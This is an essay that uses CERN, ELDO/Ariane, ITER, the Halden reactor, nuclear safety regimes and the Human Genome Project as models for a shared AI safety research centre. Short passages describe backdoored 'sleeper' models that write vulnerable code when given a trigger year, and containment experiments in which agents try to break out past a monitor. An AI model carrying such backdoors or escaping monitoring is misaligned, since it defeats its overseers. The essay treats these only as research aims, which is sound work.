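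Britain paid about a quarter of CERN's budget. In June 1968 its delegate, Brian Flowers, told the council that his government would not take part in the new project. The government's statement, which Hansard (1968) printed in full, mentioned its other commitments, the devaluation of the pound and the danger of spending too much on one branch of science. Flowers added that he personally regretted the decision. Six countries agreed to go ahead without Britain, provided it cost them no more than they had originally expected, according to Europhysics News (1970).

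West Germany wanted the machine built at Drensteinfurt, in Westphalia. When its cabinet agreed to join in December 1969, it warned that it would reconsider if the other states chose somewhere else. Ministers were due to choose the site in Geneva in January 1970, but the Swiss hosts cancelled the meeting after West Germany asked them to postpone it.

John Adams, the British engineer in charge of the project, got around the dispute by proposing to dig the tunnel next to CERN's existing laboratory and use the old accelerator to speed up the protons before they entered the new one. This removed the need to choose a new site, and his first version cost about half as much as the previous plan. But it would have started at only 150 GeV, and the physicists insisted on at least 300 GeV because a rival machine near Chicago was about to reach 400 GeV.

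In December 1970 Margaret Thatcher, then the minister for education and science, announced that Britain would join after all, using money from the existing science budget (Hansard, 1970). In February 1971 the council approved a larger version of Adams's plan, with a ceiling of 1,150 million Swiss francs over eight years. Adams ran the project as a separate laboratory with its own administration until 1976 (CERN, *300 GeV Laboratory Programme, 1969*), so one person was clearly responsible for the accelerator. It reached 400 GeV in June 1976 (Europhysics News, *Research with CERN 400 GeV Accelerator*, 1976).

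### How CERN changed national plans

CERN had no authority to close British laboratories, but its new machine gave the British government a reason to close two British accelerators. It cost about £14 million a year at 1971 exchange rates, when Britain was spending roughly £18 million a year on nuclear and particle physics at home. Britain could have built such a machine alone only by giving up most of its other work in the field.

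In 1968 British physicists' funding body offered to cut its domestic spending by about a third to pay for Britain's share of the proposed 300 GeV accelerator. The cut would have meant closing at least one national accelerator. The government was not persuaded, and a minister, Shirley Williams, objected that the offer assumed the new machine would be in Britain, which looked unlikely, according to Hansard's *300 GeV Nuclear Accelerator*.

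After Britain joined, its physicists largely got the bargain they had proposed. In the late 1970s Williams told Parliament that the accelerator at Daresbury had closed and the one at the Rutherford Laboratory soon would. Scientists could use facilities abroad instead, she said, and the closures released money for other subjects, particularly engineering (Hansard's *Science Research Council*). A British article in the same 1976 issue of Europhysics News complained that a country trying to balance its national and international programmes only partly controlled the international ones.

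CERN had less influence in West Germany, which went on expanding its own laboratory in Hamburg. In October 1975 the German government approved a new machine there for colliding electrons with positrons. British physicists had planned a similar one but soon had to drop it, because Europe did not need two. One country's programme could therefore change another's plans without CERN's involvement. National programmes also helped CERN, which used a superconducting cable developed by the Rutherford Laboratory in the magnets of its Large Hadron Collider.

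### A rocket with nobody in charge

ELDO's members wanted to launch satellites without depending on the United States. Britain had cancelled its Blue Streak missile in 1960 and offered it as the first stage of a joint rocket called Europa. France built the second stage and West Germany the third. Italy built a test satellite, while Belgium and the Netherlands handled ground control and telemetry, the measurements a rocket sends back by radio.

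Each country had its own reasons for joining ELDO. As Badenoch explains in *Europa 2 as collection of national projects*, the French stage also helped France develop missiles for its nuclear weapons, and West Germany could return to rocketry through a peaceful project. Each government hired and supervised its own companies. ELDO's small staff could specify how the stages should fit together but could not order a French or German company to change its design.

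Europa flew ten times between 1964 and 1970. The first flights tested the British stage alone and mostly went well. Problems began when engineers added the other stages. The French stage did not fire on either flight in 1967, and the German stage failed in 1968 and 1969. In 1970 all three stages fired, but the protective nose cone did not come off, so the rocket was too heavy to reach orbit.

An improved version, Europa 2, flew once. It took off from French Guiana on 5 November 1971 and exploded after about two and a half minutes. The French space agency traces the failure to the unit that measured the rocket's motion (CNES's *Europa 2*). According to Inventing Europe's *Europe goes up with a bang*, the inquiry blamed the way the parts were joined together more than the parts themselves. Both accounts can be right, because a unit that works on its own may fail if it is badly connected to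 the rest of the rocket.

By then the members had been quarrelling over money for years. Britain threatened to withdraw in the mid-1960s, and the others made concessions to keep it (Krige and Russo, 2000, *A History of the European Space Agency*). Britain and Italy pulled out of the project in 1969, and France and West Germany paid 90 per cent of the cost of Europa 2, according to the encyclopedia daviddarling.info. The two gave up on Europa 2 as well in April 1973. ELDO had planned to build 15 launchers, according to the Deutsches Museum's *Europa-Launcher rocket*, and none of those it launched had put a satellite into orbit.

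Better management alone probably would not have saved ELDO. British governments doubted that Europe should have its own launcher when they could buy launches from the Americans, and a stronger ELDO staff could not have removed that doubt. But divided control made a difficult engineering job harder, because each country could show that its own stage met the specification while nobody was responsible for making the whole rocket work.

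### What changed with Ariane and ESA

In July 1973 European ministers agreed to a bargain in which each of the three biggest countries led a project it cared about. France would lead Ariane, a new rocket; West Germany would lead Spacelab, a laboratory that flew inside the American space shuttle; and Britain would lead a communications satellite for ships. Two years later the governments founded ESA, which took over these projects and replaced both ELDO and a sister organisation for space science.

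France paid more than 60 per cent of Ariane's development costs and promised to cover large overruns. In return, its space agency, CNES, became the prime contractor, solely responsible for the whole rocket. Companies in other countries still built many of the parts, but they now worked to CNES's orders. The designers based Ariane's first stage on one that ELDO had planned for Europa 3. The first Ariane reached orbit on 24 December 1979, and three of its first four flights succeeded.

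ESA's convention divides the agency's work into mandatory and optional programmes. Every member has to pay for the science programme, according to its national income. Most other work, including rockets and Earth observation, is optional, and the states that want a project negotiate how much each will pay. A country with no interest in rockets can therefore stay out of Ariane without leaving ESA or stopping other members from going ahead.

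ESA's members, like Euratom's, expect a "fair return" in contracts. ESA measures this by dividing a country's share of the contracts by its share of the contributions. If Italy paid 20 per cent of the money and its companies received 15 per cent of the contracts, Italy's figure would be 0.75. Under the original rules, a figure below 0.8 obliged ESA to take special measures to correct the balance. The rule gives finance ministers a reason to keep paying, but it can also mean that a company gets work because of its nationality when a better or cheaper one is available elsewhere.

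The convention also set the aim of gradually merging national space programmes into the European one as completely as possible. Governments have never come close to doing this. France, Germany and Italy still have their own space agencies, and several members run military satellites outside ESA. Even so, Ariane became the leading commercial launcher of the 1980s and 1990s.

American policy also gave France a strong reason to pay for most of Ariane. In the early 1970s NASA would launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, only if its owners agreed not to use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. After that, France could no longer assume that the Americans would launch whatever it built.

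### ITER's parts from seven members

ITER's members make most of their payments in kind, by supplying parts made by their own industries. Europe pays about 45 per cent of the construction cost and each of the other members about 9 per cent. The central ITER Organization specifies a part and agrees with a member how much credit it will receive. The member's domestic agency then hires companies to make the part, pays the actual cost and ships it to France, where the central staff assemble the reactor.

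Governments accepted this because they wanted their own companies to learn how to build fusion reactors. They even split single components. Science (2014) reported that factories in South Korea and Europe were each making parts of the 5,000-tonne vacuum vessel. By December 2013 the domestic agencies had signed agreements covering 82 per cent of the total value of in-kind parts, according to Motojima (2013), ITER's director-general at the time.

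In-kind payment gives the central staff and the agencies conflicting incentives. Suppose the central engineers want to change a part so that it costs €20 million more but saves €50 million when they assemble the reactor. The agency supplying the part has to pay the extra €20 million and gets no extra credit for it, so it will probably resist, even though the project would save €30 million overall.

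ITER's members require an outside assessment of its management every two years, and the one in 2013 was scathing. Madia & Associates, an American firm, carried it out, according to Fusion Power Associates, a group that promotes fusion research. The assessors called the leadership "weak" and found that it lacked a sense of urgency (Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*). Science reported that domestic agencies sometimes bypassed the central managers and put pressure on them through the ITER council, which acted only when all its members agreed.

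In 2005, officials expected the US contribution to ITER to total $1.1 billion and end in 2013. By 2014, they expected it to total $3.9 billion and end in 2032, according to the American Institute of Physics.

In February 2014 the council approved reforms in response to all the assessors' recommendations (ITER Organization's *ITER Council approves actions to improve project management* (2014)). The biggest changes followed in 2015, when Bernard Bigot became director-general. He gained more power over technical decisions, along with a reserve fund for design changes, so a domestic agency no longer had to bear the whole cost of an improvement. He also sat with the heads of the domestic agencies on a new executive board that could settle disputes quickly. These changes gave ITER's central managers some of the authority that CNES had over Ariane from the start.

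The work went faster for some years, but ITER still fell behind. In 2016 the managers planned to switch the reactor on in 2025. In 2022 they announced that sections of the vacuum vessel did not match closely enough to be welded and that some cooling pipes had cracked. Under the schedule they published in July 2024, research will begin in 2034, and the reactor will not use deuterium and tritium, the fuel it needs to produce large amounts of fusion power, until 2039. They put the extra cost at about €5 billion. The exact total is unknown because the members do not all report what their parts really cost, but most estimates are above €20 billion.

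ITER does not fully control its own site because its founding agreement requires it to follow French nuclear safety law. In early 2022, the French regulator barred staff from starting to weld the vessel until they answered its questions. A host state can therefore regulate an international body on its territory, but the body has no similar power over the host.

One political advantage of in-kind payment is that members who depend on each other's parts have a reason to keep working together during a conflict. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the other ITER members could not easily have replaced the parts that Russian factories were making. Russia stayed in the project and delivered a large ring-shaped magnet early in 2023.

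ITER's members also run fusion programmes of their own. Europe and Japan have a separate partnership, the Broader Approach, which includes a reactor in Japan that first produced plasma in 2023. Fusion for Energy's *Annual Report 2013* described the partnership as going well in a year when ITER was disappointing. China is building another experimental reactor at home, and American companies have raised billions of dollars to build their own. ITER cannot stop these projects. If one of them produces large amounts of fusion power first, some members may wonder why they are still paying for ITER.

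### Control of the machine and control of the members

| | Who controlled the shared machine | Who controlled national programmes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's 300 GeV project | CERN, through one project director | National governments | The machine exceeded its planned energy, and Britain closed two accelerators |
| ELDO's Europa | Each government controlled its own part | National governments | No satellite reached orbit, and the members gave up |
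| ESA's Ariane | CNES, on behalf of the states that paid | National governments | Ariane reached orbit on its first flight |
| ITER | A central office and seven agencies, with more central power after 2015 | National governments and private companies | The reactor is unfinished, late and over budget |

Europa and Ariane make the best comparison. Several of the same countries worked on both, less than ten years apart, and Ariane succeeded after they put one organisation in charge of the whole rocket. But France also paid much more for Ariane and wanted it more, and its engineers had learned from Europa's failures. Central control probably helped, but it may not have been enough without a government willing to pay most of the cost.

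ITER's assessors blamed divided authority for much of the project's delay, and the members responded by strengthening the central organisation. But the reactor is much harder to build than a rocket, so it might have been late under any management. CERN had a simpler job than ITER or ELDO because it bought what it needed with members' money and assembled the machine itself.

None of these projects needed authority over national programmes. France could develop missiles and Germany could build accelerators without harming the joint work. Euratom also left national programmes alone, but it had no machine that its members needed and could not get elsewhere.

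However, these organisations were set up to build things, and none had to prevent anything. CERN's experiments worked just as well whatever Germany's national laboratory in Hamburg did. A shared AI agency could also run good experiments whatever the frontier labs did, but its members would want those labs to act on the results.

### Whether AI safety has a machine of this kind

Several proposals for AI use CERN's name, though safety researchers have no obvious equivalent of an accelerator. The most likely candidate is a large computing centre reserved for safety experiments. European states already buy computers together through EuroHPC, a joint body founded in 2018, and share time on them. One of them, JUPITER in western Germany, has about 24,000 advanced chips, but scientists in every field compete to use it.

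A safety centre with 10,000 chips, each carrying out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would have a total capacity of 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Belfield estimates that OpenAI needed 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, so the centre could repeat that work in roughly 58 days. Belfield expects the largest training runs of 2030 to be 10,000 times bigger, and one of those would take the same centre about 1,600 years.

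The centre would therefore always be well behind the frontier labs unless its members paid far more. CERN's 300 GeV machine was also behind, four years later than the American machine near Chicago, but Europhysics News expected better beams and greater reliability to make up for most of the delay. CERN's physicists later adapted the machine to collide protons with antiprotons, and in 1983 they used it to discover the W and Z particles.

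AI safety researchers have a harder problem than particle physicists, because protons are the same in every laboratory, while an AI model from 2023 may lack both the abilities and the faults of one from 2026. Safety researchers would have to check whether each important result still held for newer models, and they would need a lab's permission to do so.

### What a shared centre could study without frontier models

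For many experiments, being able to change a model matters more than having the best one. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe computer code when the instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with hidden weaknesses when the instructions gave it as 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Because the researchers had put it there, they knew what a good test should detect. A shared centre could plant different faults in dozens of downloadable models and invite outside teams to look for them.

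It could also train families of models from scratch and save copies during training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, did this in 2023 with sixteen small models called Pythia, saving 154 copies of each. Researchers can use the copies to find out when a model first showed a particular behaviour. With more computing power, they could test whether a warning sign in a small model also appears in one a hundred times larger. Companies rarely publish the records outsiders would need for this.

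Containment research would also suit the centre. Its staff could put AI agents inside a sealed copy of a company's network, give them a reason to break out and measure how often a monitoring system caught them. In verification research, one team could run a secret training job on several thousand chips while another tried to detect it. The second team's success would depend much more on the chips and the measuring equipment than on having the newest model.

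None of this would replace tests of a company's next model, though a shared centre might learn some of the same things from retired models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the models it has released for as long as the company exists. A lab might lend the centre a two-year-old model more readily than a new one. But even an old model could reveal something about how the lab made its successors, and the lab's government could still forbid sending it abroad.

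### Who would run the centre

A government with large data centres might offer computing time instead of money. This would get the work started quickly, but the government could later withdraw the time or keep out foreign staff. Members would have more control if they paid in cash, the joint centre owned its chips and one director could decide how to use them. They would still depend partly on the United States for new chips.

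ESA's rule that contracts go to each country's firms roughly in proportion to its contribution would be difficult to copy, because most of the money for a computing centre would go to one or two chip companies regardless of which countries paid. A state that contributed 10 per cent might instead receive its share in computing time and jobs for its researchers. This would please universities, but it might not satisfy a minister who wanted to support national industry.

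CERN's rule on publishing would also be a problem, because a paper on how to get past a model's safeguards could help criminals. The members could publish most of the work and put the sensitive tests in an optional programme for states that trusted one another. But as they moved more of the important research into that programme, the members outside it would get less for their money.

CERN changed British plans because physicists preferred its machine to the ones they had at home. An AI safety centre could attract university researchers in the same way, since few of them can get thousands of chips for months at a time. It would have much less influence on the frontier labs, whose researchers already have bigger computers and the newest models.

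## Nuclear safety research and standards without enforcement

From 1958 to 2018, a group of countries shared a small test reactor at Halden, in southern Norway, to learn how nuclear fuel behaves and fails. They kept their own power stations and could ignore anything the Halden scientists found. This is the closest precedent for a shared AI safety agency whose members keep their own labs.

### How Halden's members paid and chose experiments

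Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) ran the reactor, and the project belonged to what is now the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD. By 1999 its members came from 21 countries and included regulators, research institutes, power companies and reactor makers, so regulators received the same data as the companies that had to follow their rules.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would pay $2.85 million, a share set by an OECD formula, for the results of a three-year programme costing $40 million, according to Travers (1999), in *NRC Plans to Participate in the OECD Halden Reactor Project During 2000-2002*. The payment was subject to Congress providing the money. Norway, which has no nuclear power stations, paid far more. Its share was about 30 per cent according to World Nuclear News' *Halden Reactor to be decommissioned*, and about 35 per cent according to IFE's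 *The Halden Reactor Project*.

Members agreed on a joint programme every three years, and a board approved the work and the budget every year. The 14 full members each had a vote. Eleven associates, including General Electric and Russia's Kurchatov Institute, could attend meetings but not vote. Members could also buy experiments and keep the results private. The project depended on this income, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

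In a typical experiment, engineers fitted a short fuel rod with instruments, put it in the reactor and watched how it changed over months or years. They varied the power and the chemistry of the water, and in some tests they cut off the cooling to simulate an accident. They had done more than 300 experiments in the reactor by 1999. Other Halden researchers built copies of control rooms and studied operators' mistakes, and the NRC used their work in its guidance on alarms and staffing.

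### From a fuel measurement to a binding condition

Most power reactors burn pellets of uranium dioxide inside metal tubes. Radiation damages the pellets, so they conduct heat less well and get hotter in the middle. Earlier tests of this effect had been inconclusive, but from about 1990 thermometers in Halden's fuel rods provided good evidence of it.

The effect grows with burnup, the amount of energy a tonne of fuel has produced. Before 1990, Halden's published temperature data went up to about 40 gigawatt-days per tonne, but the NRC later let American power stations burn fuel to 62.

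Fuel companies predict these temperatures with computer programs that the NRC has to approve. Power companies then use the programs to show that the metal tubes would stay below 2,200 °F in a severe loss of cooling. Several of the programs left out the damage to the pellets and so predicted temperatures that were too low. Engineers had adjusted these programs to match measurements of the gas that fuel gives off, so they could predict the gas correctly even when their temperatures were wrong.

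By 1999 the NRC had used Halden's data to improve its own checking programs, Travers reported. But it did not make the fuel companies correct theirs, and it alerted the industry to the problem only in 2009, according to the NRC. In December 2011 Westinghouse reported that the effect could raise the peak temperature at one plant by more than 100 °F. If the plant had earlier calculated 2,150 °F, for example, the corrected figure would have exceeded the limit. The NRC then asked 11 plants for information, Nuclear Engineering International reported in *NRC requests fuel performance info from 11 nuclear plants*.

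NRC staff explained the delay to an advisory committee, as recorded in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (2013). One official, Paul Clifford, blamed the use of old programs far outside the conditions they were designed for. He said the NRC found it hard to withdraw approval because plants' licences cited the programs. He also suggested it had perhaps been wrong to allow 62 gigawatt-days when the data went only up to 40. A committee member, Sam Armijo, said people had known about the problem for perhaps 10 or 15 years. Others thought power companies were slow to adopt newer programs for business reasons.

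The finding eventually led to a binding requirement. When the NRC approved PRIME, a newer General Electric program, it required the company to report every five years on any new data and show that the program still fit the data. Clifford wanted similar conditions on future programs. The NRC had not decided whether to apply them to older ones.

Another Halden finding has had less effect on American rules. NEA's *Safety Significance of the Halden IFA-650 LOCA Test Results* (2010) reports that heavily used fuel broke into fragments and spilled out when its tube burst in an accident test. The fuel had a burnup of 92 gigawatt-days per tonne, well above the American limit. The NRC took more notice when fuel with a burnup of about 70, closer to the limit, also broke up in tests at Studsvik in Sweden.

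NRC (2011) said Halden's accident tests supported its work on a new emergency cooling rule. According to NRC, its staff later decided that the rule could go ahead without requirements on fuel fragments. They finished a draft in March 2016, and the commissioners sent it back in April 2024 (Federal Register, 2025).

Findings that save money are easier to put to use. Halden's work on how radiation helps cracks grow in metal allowed the NRC to estimate that growth more accurately. American plants could then carry out fewer inspections and spend less time shut down.

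### The closure, the false data and FIDES

IFE's nuclear operations lost more than €18 million in seven years, and in 2018 its board closed the reactor because the institute could not bear the financial risk alone, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The members had kept renewing the joint programme for sixty years, but they had left Norway with most of the risk of owning an old reactor. *Experiment Design for Prototypic In-Pile LOCA Evaluations* describes the closure as unexpected. It left Western countries without a reactor able to do this kind of accident test.

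In 2019, while IFE was reorganising after the closure, its staff told it that some old results might be false. An investigation of eight private projects found misconduct in five, which had been carried out for four customers between 1995 and 2003.

*Tilsyn ved Institutt for energiteknikk* (2024), a report by Norway's nuclear safety regulator, DSA, describes how staff at the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) misled customers about their experiments. A hidden step in the software altered the raw measurements so that an experiment appeared to meet the customer's specifications. Staff also changed the equipment without telling customers, and at least once they kept two sets of drawings, one for the customer and one showing the real set-up. One altered experiment leaked contaminated water. The investigators thought the main reason was that IFE was short of money in the early 1990s and needed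 the income from private customers.

Three of the four customers said the false data had not affected safety, and the fourth did not answer, according to IFE's *Report on the Halden reactor investigation*. Norwegian prosecutors declined to open a case.

Spot checks found no sign of falsification in the joint programme. The investigators thought this was because all the member countries could see the results. IFE says the joint programme had no irregularities at all, but spot checks cannot establish that. Still, the difference between the joint and private work is a good reason for a shared AI agency to avoid depending on private testing contracts with labs.

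In 2021 the NEA started FIDES, a framework that spreads joint fuel experiments across reactors in several countries. For example, members can use an American reactor, TREAT, and a Japanese one, NSRR, to study how used fuel reacts to a sudden surge of power. Closing one reactor would no longer end the whole programme, but each owner still decides how much reactor time to offer. The Halden project continues without its reactor, and the NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects* lists the project's fuel and materials work as running until 2026.

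### Standards that states may ignore

Besides inspecting nuclear material, the IAEA writes safety standards. These bind the agency in its own operations and bind states in projects the agency assists. For all other work, governments can adopt, change or ignore them.

The standards begin with ten general principles, one of which is that the operator has the main responsibility for safety. More specific requirements follow, with guides on how to meet them. A requirement might be that a plant can cool its reactor after losing its normal electricity supply, and a guide would explain how to arrange backup power. Experts from national regulators help write the drafts, and all member states can comment on them. This makes the work slow, but a regulator is more likely to use a standard that its own staff helped to write.

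Many governments use the IAEA's safety standards. China based its first nuclear safety codes on them when it began building power stations in the 1980s. International codes for sea and air freight have adopted the IAEA's rules on transporting radioactive material, and most countries enforce those codes, so a shipping company that ignores what began as IAEA advice can break the law.

The IAEA also sends teams of foreign experts to review a plant or a regulator when a government invites them. One team recommended that the NRC approve computer programs only for limited periods. Clifford raised this at the 2013 hearing as an option for dealing with outdated fuel programs. Armijo did not object in principle, but he thought five years was too short and preferred about twenty.

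### What changed after Chernobyl

In 1983, during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, Soviet engineers found that inserting the control rods could briefly increase a reactor's power instead of reducing it. The designers knew about this flaw but did not fix it in time, and it contributed to the explosion of a reactor of the same type at Chernobyl in April 1986. The Soviet Union already had the research it needed to act, but it altered the rods and fuel in its other reactors of this type only after the accident.

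The Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments had agreed on two conventions. One obliges states to tell others about an accident whose effects may cross a border, and the other covers helping each other afterwards. Governments took much longer to agree on how plants should be run.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, legally binds its members to general duties. Each member must have a regulator with the power to license plants and enforce the rules, and keep it separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. Each must also review its existing plants, improve them where necessary, and plan to close any that it cannot improve. A government may take its energy needs into account when it decides how soon to close a plant.

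Every three years, each member writes a report on how it meets these duties. Other members read it, send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. The discussions are confidential, so officials can admit problems they might hide from newspapers. The convention has no inspectors or penalties. A government that gives a poor answer will probably face the same question three years later.

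The Convention on Nuclear Safety gave Western governments a place to raise their concerns, but it may do little to persuade a government to close an unsafe plant. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria shut down eight Soviet-built reactors between 2002 and 2009 because the European Union made closure a condition of joining and helped to pay for it. Russia, which belongs to the same convention, has kept several Chernobyl-type reactors running, with modifications.

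### Fukushima and the Vienna Declaration

Japan also belonged to the convention, yet its nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An IAEA team reviewed the regulator in 2007 and found it independent in practice, but suggested that the law should make this clearer. Japan had not changed the law when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 and three reactors melted down.

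Engineers at the plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had not built defences against it. The Japanese parliament's inquiry also found that the regulator had known about measures, shared by the United States, for keeping a reactor cool after a terrorist attack had cut its power. The regulator did not act on them or pass them on to TEPCO. The inquiry thought the accident might have been avoidable if TEPCO had adopted them.

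The Fukushima accident led to more change than the reviews had. Japan set up an independent regulator in 2012 and let reactors restart only after they met new rules. In the United States, the NRC ordered plants to prepare portable pumps and generators for a long loss of power. EU countries tested all their plants against extreme floods, earthquakes and power failures.

The international response was weaker. The IAEA's director-general, Yukiya Amano, suggested that the agency review randomly chosen plants, but the action plan that governments approved in September 2011 only encouraged them to invite reviewers.

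Switzerland then proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have required new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releasing material that would contaminate the surroundings for years. Governments would also have had to apply these aims to existing plants, which might have meant expensive alterations. At a conference in February 2015, the United States and others opposed the amendment. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave countries bound by different versions of the convention.

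The members instead agreed unanimously on the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. It has much the same aims for new plants, but for existing ones it aims only for improvements that are "reasonably practicable". The declaration is not legally binding, but members promised to explain in their national reports how they were applying it.

EU governments had already gone further among themselves. In 2014 they put a very similar aim into a directive, which member states must write into national law and the European Commission can enforce through the EU's court. They also agreed to jointly review one safety topic every six years. Many of the same governments made this aim binding within the EU, where a court and a common legal system already existed, but could not get the rest of the world to do so.

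### Why operators let other operators inspect them

Nuclear operators founded their own international body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in Moscow in 1989 after Chernobyl. It followed the example of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American companies had set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A valve had stuck open there, as one had at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but the warning from Ohio had not reached the staff.

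For a WANO review, a team of experienced staff from other plants spends two or three weeks watching people work, interviewing them and comparing what they see with best practice elsewhere. The team gives its findings to the plant's managers, and WANO doesn't publish them. After Fukushima, WANO decided to review each plant about every four years instead of every six.

Nuclear operators accept inspection by their peers partly because an accident at one company's plant can hurt all the others. Italy gave up nuclear power after Chernobyl, and Germany closed eight reactors within months of Fukushima. Under American law, every reactor owner may have to pay more than $150 million per reactor towards the damage from an accident at another company's plant. American power companies insure their plants through a mutual insurer that considers ratings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)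 when it sets premiums. Plants in different regions seldom compete for the same customers, so a visiting engineer learns few secrets that could help a competitor.

Peer pressure may still need support from a regulator. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a harsh letter to the company's directors, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. The letter probably helped force them out, but the NRC's order was already costing the company money every day.

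### What the shared arrangements achieved

Plants have become more reliable since WANO began. Its members' figures show that unplanned automatic shutdowns fell by roughly two-thirds between 1990 and the mid-2000s. This is the best sign that sharing experience works, but we cannot tell how much of the fall was due to WANO. Regulators were also stricter after Chernobyl, equipment improved, and a plant loses money whenever it stops. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulation and the concentration of ownership had improved the operating performance of American reactors by about 10 per cent. They measured electricity output rather than safety, but their result suggests how much the owners' financial incentives mattered.

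Serious accidents are too rare to settle the question. Almost every country with nuclear power belongs to at least one of these bodies, so there is no good comparison group.

The evidence is clearer for particular changes. Halden deserves credit for discovering that used fuel runs hotter than the old programs predicted, because the NRC's specialists had no other source of temperature measurements from inside working fuel. The NRC made companies respond, though it was partly responsible for the delay. The accident and the new regulator brought about the changes at Japanese plants after 2011. WANO and the IAEA probably had their greatest effect on managers who already wanted to improve and needed to know how.

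### Regulators with legal powers

When the Halden finding became a problem for Westinghouse, the NRC already had a legal limit of 2,200 °F to compare it with. The agency also licensed every American power reactor, could demand information from the owners, and could refuse to approve a fuel program, so the shared project only had to supply the measurements.

A shared AI agency would usually have no equivalent of a nuclear regulator to receive its results. The United States does not license frontier models, and British law does not require a developer to hold back a model that scores above a set level on a hacking test. The European Commission comes closest because it has powers over models on the EU market, but most frontier labs are outside its territory.

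AI labs also have fewer reasons than power companies to let each other's staff visit. They compete for the same customers, and a visitor from a rival could learn very valuable methods. No law makes Anthropic pay for an accident at OpenAI. But a serious accident at one lab might bring strict regulation on all of them, so they have some interest in each other's safety.

National regulation can also weaken. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed rewriting its rules for licensing reactors. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes would remove "unnecessary conservatism", according to Power Magazine, and he hoped to have a final version ready for the commissioners around the end of the year. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) can give its members evidence about how much safety margin a reactor needs, but it can't make the NRC require that margin.

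Governments that want to use shared AI research as the NRC used Halden's would therefore have to pass their own laws. They could start by giving a national regulator the power to demand information, which the NRC used in 2012 before it knew whether any of the 11 plants was unsafe. The regulator could then require a lab to say whether a fault found by the shared agency also affected its unreleased models.

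## How countries share genome data and influenza samples

American nuclear regulators had the legal power to demand information from power companies. Nobody had that power over the countries that sequenced the human genome in the 1990s, or over those that send influenza viruses to the World Health Organization (WHO). Most shared their data or samples anyway. A few held back, as members of a shared AI agency might, and the others had to find ways to persuade them.

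### Dividing up the human genome

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and worked out the order of the roughly three billion chemical units, or bases, in human DNA. Centres in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Japan and China did the work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for 90 per cent of the human sequencing, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018).

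Each centre announced on a shared website which stretch of DNA it planned to sequence, so that no other centre would repeat the work. Japanese teams worked on chromosome 21, for example, and the French national centre on chromosome 14. From 1997 a centre could claim only about three times as much DNA as it had released the year before, which made it harder to reserve a region and then neglect it.

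The centres also had to agree how soon to share their results. Since 1992 American rules had given researchers six months to do so. John Sulston in Britain and Robert Waterston in the United States had been sequencing a nematode worm together and releasing their data daily. At a meeting of about 50 scientists and officials in Bermuda in February 1996, Sulston and Waterston proposed doing the same for human DNA.

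Sequencing machines read short fragments of DNA, and software joins the overlapping ones into longer assemblies. Under the Bermuda Principles, sequencing centres agreed to put every assembly of more than 1,000 bases online, preferably within a day, and to send finished sequences to public databases immediately. They also agreed that nobody should patent raw sequences whose function was unknown.

Some scientists disliked the plan. Maynard Olson, a geneticist who boycotted the meeting, thought researchers needed more than 24 hours to find out whether their machines were working properly.

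### How the funders enforced daily release

The vote in Bermuda did not bind anyone. Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the project, later recalled that most people in the room had no authority to decide. The Wellcome Trust made the principles a condition of its grants in 1996. That April the NIH told its grant holders to release data "as rapidly as possible". A 1980 American law gave them the right to patent their discoveries, so the NIH could not forbid it. It did warn them against patenting raw sequences and said it would watch what they did.

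Even with these conditions, some centres were still releasing data only every three months in 1997. But the annual meetings compared each centre's output with its promises, so everyone could see which centres were late. Elbert Branscomb, who ran the US Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called this "punishment by public humiliation".

Germany's research ministry was the most reluctant to accept immediate release of data. Researchers in Germany could keep their results confidential for up to six months, and the ministry had promised eight drug and chemical companies three months of privileged access after that. The ministry wanted the delay because immediate release could rule out a European patent on a valuable gene. American law let inventors apply for a patent up to a year after publishing a discovery, but European law did not.

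In March 1997 Collins and a colleague at the Department of Energy wrote to the ministry that if the restrictions continued, Germany would not really be taking part in the project. André Rosenthal, a leading German sequencer, threatened to refuse a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish immediately. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted the sequencing groups, but it kept the rule for other German genome laboratories until 2004. The ministry later said it could not trace any patents to the delay.

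Japan's science agency checked finished sequences before releasing them, which could take up to six months. After the American and British funders sent a stern letter in 1998, the agency let scientists in a new programme follow the principles under an unwritten understanding. The French centre released its own human data daily but could not promise to do the same for joint projects, partly because the research ministry wanted patents. China joined in 1999, after its funders accepted daily release.

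Grant conditions gave the NIH and the Wellcome Trust direct leverage only over scientists who needed their money. Germany and Japan paid for their own sequencing, so the funders had to rely on the threat of exclusion or damaged relations. The threat was credible because the American and British centres could have finished the genome without them.

### Competition with Celera

In May 1998 the American biologist Craig Venter announced a company, later named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome sooner and more cheaply than the public project. It would use new machines that could run around the clock, skip the slow work of mapping the chromosomes first, and rely on computers to put the DNA fragments in order. Venter planned to release data every three months, sell subscriptions to a database and patent some of the genes.

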